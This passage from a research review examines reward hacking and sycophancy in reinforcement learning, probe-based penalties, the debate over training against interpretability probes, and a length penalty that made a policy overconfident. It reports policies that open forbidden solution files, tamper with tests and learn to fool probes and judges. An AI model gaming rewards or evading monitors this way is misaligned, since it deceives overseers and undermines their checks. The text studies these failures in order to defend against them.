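One of the paper's other tasks tested sycophancy in medical advice. Patients suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. Answers that matched a physician's earned 1 point, and wrong answers that agreed with the patient earned 0.5. A simple probe penalty didn't reduce sycophancy. Combining a lower threshold, easier questions and dropping flagged answers reduced it by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a policy trained without the reward for agreement. Performance fell by only 1.2 points.

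*Drop the Act* (2026) uses a frozen reader to apply a similar filter to reasoning that a model writes for show. If an answer's average reading exceeds a threshold, the filter sets that answer's advantage to zero. The policy gains by staying below the threshold but not by lowering the reading further, whereas a proportional penalty rewards every reduction.

### When the honest route is easy

Fel and colleagues obtained much better results on a number puzzle. The policy, Qwen3.5-9B, had to reach a target number and could find it in a file it had been told not to open. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated this behavior, and the policies solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. The penalty worked with a live reader, with or without backpropagation, and with a separate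 frozen model as the reader.

The policies also behaved better on chess puzzles that were not part of training, opening a forbidden solution file in at most 0.4% of attempts, compared with 30% before training. Policies trained with the frozen reader solved 71% of the puzzles honestly, and those trained with live readers solved 48–60%.

The number puzzle had an easy honest solution, because the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt. In the programming tasks, the small models could solve few of the problems, so hacking was often their only way to earn a high reward. To test the effect of difficulty, Wu and Tang gave the models easier problems with no penalty. Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B went back to tampering. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that all unmonitored runs hacked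 on its hard problems, but only 60% did on its easy ones.

When a reward model favours flattery and a probe penalizes it, a policy can raise its reward without flattery by improving its answers. Once it has made the easy improvements, exploiting the probe's errors may be easier than improving further, so a penalty that works early in training could fail later.

### The dispute over training on probes

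Some researchers object to any use of interpretability tools in training. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 objection: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Yudkowsky argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces fewer bad thoughts but also makes the remaining ones harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025.

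A developer who never trains on a probe can use it as an independent check on whether training worked. Once the probe is part of the reward, a good reading could mean either that the policy improved or that the probe stopped working. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a 2026 review of the experiments, credits Daniel Kokotajlo with the best statement of the rule, which is essentially that developers should reserve some measure of alignment and not train on it or on anything remotely similar.

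*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* accepts Yudkowsky's point but argues that different methods may reduce misalignment and interpretability at very different rates. The experiments support this. Backpropagating through Fel and colleagues' original probe degraded it far more than using its reading as a reward did, even though both methods reduced harmful behaviour.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) defends research on these methods but does not claim that they are ready for use in the largest models. Nanda argues that all alignment training optimizes an imperfect measure, and that it is an empirical question whether measures of a model's internals are worse than measures of its behaviour. Nanda also argues that training tends to take the easiest route, so if good behaviour is easy to learn, fooling the probe only has to be harder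 than learning the good behaviour.

One commenter objected that this misses the main reason for the rule. Developers can train on behaviour and still inspect the model's internals, but if they train on the internals too, they may have nothing left to inspect. The commenter also expected AI companies to adopt any useful method unless someone had already shown that it caused harm. Nanda replied that there are many ways to check a model's internals, so nonlinear probes might still work after linear ones fail. Nanda also said that other researchers could easily test for damage.

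The two sides also disagree about whether to retrain the probe while the policy trains. Nanda prefers to keep it fixed, because repeated retraining pushes the policy to become unreadable to any probe. After training against a fixed probe, on this view, a developer can probably fit a new one. The evidence is mixed. In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness runs, a new linear probe worked whether the training probe had been fixed or refitted. But in their vision experiments, even nonlinear probes could not recover a concept after repeated linear erasure at the last layer.

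Evidence conflicts on whether a penalty without backpropagation changes the policy's representations. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues in which general deception probes failed after ordinary reinforcement learning, and adding a probe penalty did not increase the shift in representations. Strong probe and KL penalties produced honest policies in all four models they studied. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, which Nanda co-wrote, concludes that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to teach a policy to shift its representations.

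Fel and colleagues' number puzzle suggests that at least some of the shift is a side effect. With a separate frozen model as the reader, changing the policy's hidden states could not have earned any reward, yet the original probe's accuracy on the policy still fell from 98% to around 90%. The result doesn't rule out an additional effect when the reader is live.

Most of the favourable evidence for frozen readers here comes from *Features as Rewards* and Fel and colleagues' paper. Both are from Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in the dispute because it is testing a platform for training language models with methods of this kind. Replication by others would therefore be valuable.

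### What makes a probe held-out

A held-out probe is one that training never used. Developers can fit it to different examples or a different layer, or fit a new probe after training. Keeping a probe out of the reward doesn't guarantee that it gives independent evidence.

Putting the monitoring probe at a different layer from the training probe may not keep it accurate. When Fel and colleagues backpropagated through a probe at layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward. The gradient also passes through the earlier layers, so it can change them too.

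Different monitors can also share weaknesses. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, policies trained against one language-model judge reduced its accuracy by 43%. They also reduced the accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in training, by 30% to 34%. Probes fitted to similar examples could likewise fail together.

Fitting a new probe after training requires fresh labels, ideally for answers written by the trained policy. If people or a reliable judge can supply those labels, they can also measure the behaviour directly, so the new probe mainly saves the work of labelling further answers.

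Fel and colleagues checked their probes on answers from the original model or from an existing dataset, not on text written by the trained policy. These checks isolate changes in representation, but they don't show whether a probe would recognize bad behaviour in the policy's new answers. This limitation matters most for a frozen reward model, because changing the text is then the only way to lower the probe's reading.

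### Why erasure may leave the probe usable

A commenter on Nanda's essay pointed out that a reward model with a linear head is essentially a probe on the last hidden state. Ordinary RLHF therefore already trains a policy against a frozen probe. Whether the policy gains from changing a particular reading depends on how the head weights that reading.

This comparison is reasoning from the algebra, not an experimental result. Full erasure sets the reward's weight on the reading, w·p − λ, to zero, so the policy gains nothing by raising or lowering the reading alone. A heavier penalty makes the weight negative, which rewards the policy for any drop in the reading, even one caused by an error in the probe.

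An extension of the earlier Gaussian example shows the effect. Quality and flattery each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and β = 0.5. Suppose the reading equals flattery plus an unrelated error with variance 0.25, and the head computes 2·quality + reading. The table shows how far training would shift each average.

| Reward | Weight on reading | Shift in flattery | Shift in probe error | Shift in reading |
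|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Full erasure | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Penalty with λ = 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Penalty with λ = 3 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −3 |

With full erasure, the probe's reading rises by the same amount as flattery. With λ = 2, the reading falls although flattery stays the same, and with λ = 3, it falls 1.5 times as much as flattery does. The original reward also distorts the reading, but makes it too high. In this example, erasure allows more flattery than either penalty but leaves the probe a more accurate measure of it.

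The advantage comes from the zero weight, so a penalty with λ = w·p on the last hidden state would work equally well. *HARVE*'s edits would create the same problem as a heavy penalty because their strengths are above 1. To take the reading after either repair, a developer has to use the unedited hidden state.

The example assumes that the probe's errors are unrelated to quality and that the reward model has no other way to reward flattery. If better answers tend to cause certain probe errors, the reading will drift even under erasure. If the head still rewards a kind of flattery that p misses, training will favour that kind and the reading will understate the amount of flattery. No published experiment appears to have tracked one probe's accuracy while training policies under both repairs, so it is unknown how much of this advantage would remain in a real reward model.

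## A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

A policy can defeat a probe penalty by writing answers that the probe misreads. It can't fool a penalty on the number of tokens this way, because the count is exact. But a length penalty can still do harm if the policy shortens its answers by giving up something that matters. Lamparth and colleagues call the general problem "reward bias substitution", in which correcting one bias moves optimization pressure onto another, correlated feature. They produced an example with GRPO and proved that no test on fixed data can reliably detect the problem.

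### Twelve training runs

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five that Fein and colleagues had studied. The training reward was

r' = r − λ·(number of tokens)/100.

With λ = 8, a 25-token caveat lowers an answer's reward by two points. Lamparth and colleagues trained four policies at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8, changing only the random seed among the four. Each run took 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The runs used groups of four answers, a limit of 256 tokens per answer and a KL weight of β = 0.02.

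They then asked each policy 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was correct. A language model graded the answers against reference answers. They also checked general ability with 1,000 questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
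| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers dropped after pushback | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy over ten bands of confidence. The AUC measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Sycophancy, in the last row, didn't change significantly.

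The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and MMLU scores showed no problem. On TriviaQA, however, stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points with λ = 0 and by 43 points with λ = 8. The policy became more overconfident mostly because its accuracy fell by 15 points, while its stated confidence rose by 4.

The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. Sampling 1,000 questions would account for only about three points in either direction, so the four policies must have differed a lot. At λ = 4, the intervals for accuracy and confidence overlap those at λ = 0. Clear harm appeared only at λ = 8, which made answers shorter than before training.

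### Possible causes

Reinforcement learning can damage calibration without any length penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that training on a right-or-wrong reward damages it because the reward doesn't penalize guessing. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models used with PPO often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. Both explanations are unlikely here because the runs with λ = 0 used the same reward model, prompts and number of steps, and their confidence and accuracy did not change during training. A longer run might still have changed them.

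Lamparth and colleagues propose that the length penalty removed hedging. Language models tend to write longer answers when they are unsure because they add qualifications, and cutting these saves tokens. The reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, strongly penalized hedging in Fein and colleagues' tests, so it and the length penalty would both push the policy to hedge less.

The explanation is plausible but untested. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure hedging in the policies' answers, or whether the reward depended more on confidence after training. Less hedging would explain the small rise in confidence better than the large fall in accuracy. Researchers could test the explanation directly by erasing the hedging direction from the reward model and repeating the runs.

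Refusals could also have lowered accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not count them but think they are an unlikely cause, partly because the grader compared responses with reference answers. But that grader would also mark a refusal wrong. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which policies trained with PPO and a similar length penalty still got worse late in training, with over-cautious refusals as the remaining problem. Such refusals would be substitution onto a different feature.

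The pattern extends beyond length penalties. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalizing the reward hacks that a detector could catch left GRPO policies with a high rate of hacks that it couldn't catch.

### The repair as a regression

To cover length penalties, probe penalties and projections with one theory, Lamparth and colleagues describe a repair by its effect on a regression. Take a fixed set of test answers, measure features φ₁, …, φ_K of each one, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and fit the reward as a weighted sum:

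r = g₁φ₁ + … + g_Kφ_K + remainder.

The coefficient g_i is the reward's reliance on feature i. The standard repair subtracts that feature's term:

r' = r − g_iφ_i.

If a developer refits the regression to the same answers, the coefficient on the repaired feature will be exactly zero and the others will be unchanged. Least squares guarantees this for any reward model and any feature. A developer who checks for leftover bias in the data used to fit the repair will therefore always find that the repair worked.

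On other data, the coefficient may not be zero. Suppose a reward model gives one point per 100 tokens up to 200 tokens and nothing for further length. A repair fitted to answers under 200 tokens subtracts one point per 100 tokens. For a policy that writes 300-token answers, the repaired reward penalizes length, although the original reward did not depend on length in that range. Lamparth and colleagues constructed a case in which the same kind of repair is harmful when fitted to one dataset and beneficial when fitted to another with a different average of the targeted feature. Erasure at the last layer avoids this problem because the head's weight on the concept direction, w·p, is the same for every answer.

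Their definition also counts any edit that brings reliance on the targeted feature closer to zero as a repair, even if it doesn't match the standard formula. Papadatos and Freedman's penalty has the standard form, with a probe reading as the feature and a fixed λ in place of the estimated coefficient. Fein and colleagues' projection removes a direction in the hidden state instead of the measured feature, so it reduces reliance on length but may not eliminate it.

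Subtracting λφ_i changes the coefficient from g_i to g_i − λ. For a positive g_i, this brings it closer to zero only if λ is between 0 and 2g_i. The GRPO experiment may not meet this condition, because with λ = 8 the original reward would have to rise by more than four points per 100 tokens, a figure Lamparth and colleagues don't report. In their best-of-64 test, this reward model's scores had a correlation of only 0.134 with length among answers to the same prompt. At that correlation, a slope of four points per 100 tokens would require a spread of 30 points in reward for every 100 tokens of spread in length, which seems unlikely. The runs with λ = 8 therefore probably replaced a mild reward for length with a heavy penalty, rather than removing the bias.

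### Five outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the repaired reward. They ask whether the repair improved the true quality of the answers and whether it changed the average of any other spurious feature. A feature is spurious if it makes no difference to true quality once the other features are known.

| True quality | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
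|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Contaminated success |
| Same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They count the two kinds of substitution as one outcome, for five outcomes in all. They classify the runs with λ = 8 as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of true quality and stated confidence as the other spurious feature.

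The categories count a change in either direction, so a repair that also reduces a second bias is a "contaminated" success. Since most features of text correlate at least slightly, a change of exactly zero would almost never occur, so Lamparth and colleagues ignore changes smaller than the statistical noise. A small study has more noise, so it is more likely to miss a real change and find that no other feature moved.

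### Four starting policies

Their first theorem is that no score computed from fixed test data can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. They prove this by constructing four cases that look identical on the test data but have different outcomes after training.

Let the three features be length, confidence and quality. True quality is the third feature alone, but the reward model adds up all three:

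r = length + confidence + quality.

In the test answers, the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The regression gives each a coefficient of 1, and the repair subtracts length, leaving

r' = confidence + quality.

Everything a benchmark could compute from these answers is now fixed, including both rewards, every ranking and every correlation. Giving the benchmark the true quality of every test answer doesn't help, because that is also the same in all four cases.

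The cases differ only in the starting policy. Each starting policy writes answers whose features have mean 0 and variance 1, but the correlations of length with confidence (ρ_c) and with quality (ρ_q) vary. Under the Gaussian formula, training shifts the feature means by Σk/β, so removing length from the reward changes average confidence by −ρ_c/β and average quality by −ρ_q/β. The table compares training on the repaired reward with training on the original, using β = 0.5.

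| Starting policy | ρ_c | ρ_q | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | Success |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | +1 | Contaminated success |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length improves policy A, because its longer answers tend to be worse, but harms policy D, because its longer answers tend to be better. The test answers came from neither policy, so they contain no information about which effect the removal will have.

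In case C, the repair lowers confidence, which the word "substitution" would not suggest. The proof also works if ρ_c is −0.5. Confidence then rises by one standard deviation while quality falls by 0.2, as in the GRPO experiment. One would also expect a negative correlation if longer answers contain more hedging.

The proof assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting policy. If they do, and the developer knows β, the developer can predict the outcome without training by weighting each answer in proportion to exp(r'/β) and averaging. But the prediction soon becomes unreliable as optimization gets stronger. In the four cases above, the weights would be so uneven that 10,000 answers would be about as informative as three from the trained policy.

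The theorem shows that fixed tests can mislead but doesn't estimate how often they do. As some evidence on this, Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimized policies against each one. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a fixed benchmark, and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Fixed tests are therefore useful for choosing a reward model, although models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. Nobody appears to have done the same comparison for repairs.

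Whether the correlations in real answers vary as much as in the proof is also an empirical question. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore encourage endorsement. But when the models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, siding with the poster was not reliably related to reply length. In their conference abstract, Lamparth and colleagues had described the relationship as reversing when human and model judges disagreed. They also cite a study in which training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy increased both. The sign of the correlation seems to depend on the task and on the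 definition of sycophancy, and the theorem relies on this kind of variation.

### Measuring the trained policies

The second theorem states that adding measurements from the two trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. A developer trains one policy on the original reward and another on the repaired reward, collects answers from both, and compares their average quality and the average of each spurious feature. The proof is short because these same averages define the outcomes. In practice, the theorem is useful as a list of what to measure.

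True quality is what the reward model was supposed to estimate, so a developer has to measure it with a substitute, such as questions with known answers, human ratings or an independent judge. The choice of substitute can change the conclusion. If Lamparth and colleagues had measured quality only with MMLU and had not measured confidence, the runs with λ = 8 would have appeared to have no effect on quality or other biases, and a developer who wanted shorter answers would have been pleased with them.

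The guarantee also covers only the features on the developer's list. Lamparth and colleagues recommend claiming only "no substitution within the measured panel". A policy could still have moved toward a feature nobody measured, such as refusals in their own experiment. Averages can also hide changes. If half the answers became much more confident and the other half much less, average confidence could stay the same.

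A feature can also be partly spurious. Length often accompanies useful detail, so the strict definition would usually count it as relevant to quality. The classification can therefore miss substitution when the drift is toward length and much of the added text is padding.

### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training. None of the papers reported the evidence needed to certify a success.

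In five of the 30, true quality fell in at least one setting. One of these, a length penalty added to DPO, lowered the policy's win rate on a summarization task from about 56% to about 45% at one KL setting. The original researchers called the drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Another method balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data. A judge preferred the resulting policy in 25% of comparisons and the unrepaired policy in 45%, and the resulting policy's answers shrank from 198 tokens before reinforcement learning to 125 after it. Huang and colleagues' calibration and Fein and colleagues' projection are among the five only because of the best-of-64 test.

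Twelve others reported better policies but did not track enough other features. Three tracked length, and one of those also tracked refusals. The remaining 13 did not measure or isolate the repair's effect on the policy's quality. Papadatos and Freedman's probe penalty is among these 13, because they measured how sycophantic the selected comments were but not how good they were. None of the 30 measured the resulting policy's confidence, although confidence is one of the features a length repair seems most likely to affect.

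The survey shows only that evidence is missing, and many of these repairs may work well. Lamparth and colleagues also introduced the standard, so earlier researchers could not have designed their experiments to meet it. The survey does not include *BiasReducer*, whose GRPO runs come closer to meeting it than most but lack results for confidence.

### Recommended checks

For anyone who proposes a repair, Lamparth and colleagues recommend several checks:

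- Run best-of-N selection or a short GRPO run with both the original and the repaired reward. Compare the quality of the answers and, at a minimum, their length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Repeat the comparison with at least two starting policies from different model families, because the same repair can help one and harm the other.
- Measure quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.
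- Report the spread of the rewards before and after the repair.
- Fit the repair to differences between answers to the same prompt.
- Fit it again to a second dataset with a different source of labels, such as human instead of model judgments, and see whether the outcome changes.
- If quality falls, try weaker versions of the repair. If one of them improves on the original reward, the full repair was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information.

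The GRPO experiment includes a small version of the last check. TriviaQA accuracy was 56% with no penalty, 52% with λ = 4 and 41% with λ = 8. The weaker penalty reduced accuracy less, but there is no evidence that any positive λ would have improved it. The experiment tested only one intermediate value, so a much smaller penalty might still have helped.

These checks take far more compute than scoring a benchmark. Testing a single repair with two rewards, two starting policies and four seeds would require 16 training runs. Lamparth and colleagues' own experiment needed 12 runs and used only one starting policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it doesn't meet their full standard either. Best-of-N takes less compute and could rule out some bad repairs early, but it cannot replace the training runs.

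### Token counts and probe readings

The experiment penalized token count, so it tested neither a probe penalty nor erasure. A probe reading differs from a token count, and the differences could make substitution better or worse. With a probe, the policy might also exploit the probe's errors, in addition to any substitution.

A probe's direction may also mix several features. If the long examples used to fit a length direction contain more caveats than the short ones, the direction will include some hedging. Penalizing that direction would discourage hedging directly as well as through length, and confidence could rise further than it did with the token-count penalty. The effect of erasing it would depend on the head's combined weight on the mixture. If the reward model scored long answers slightly higher but hedged answers much lower, that weight could be negative, and erasure would raise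 the scores of long, hedged answers.

In the Gaussian model, the side effect on a second feature is proportional to the strength of the repair, λ. If Skywork-Llama-8B originally gave one point per 100 tokens, an invented but plausible figure, removing exactly that preference would move confidence only an eighth as far as the penalty with λ = 8 did. GRPO's rescaling and the nonlinearity of real policies make this ratio approximate. No published experiment appears to have measured a policy's confidence after training on a reward model with length erased.
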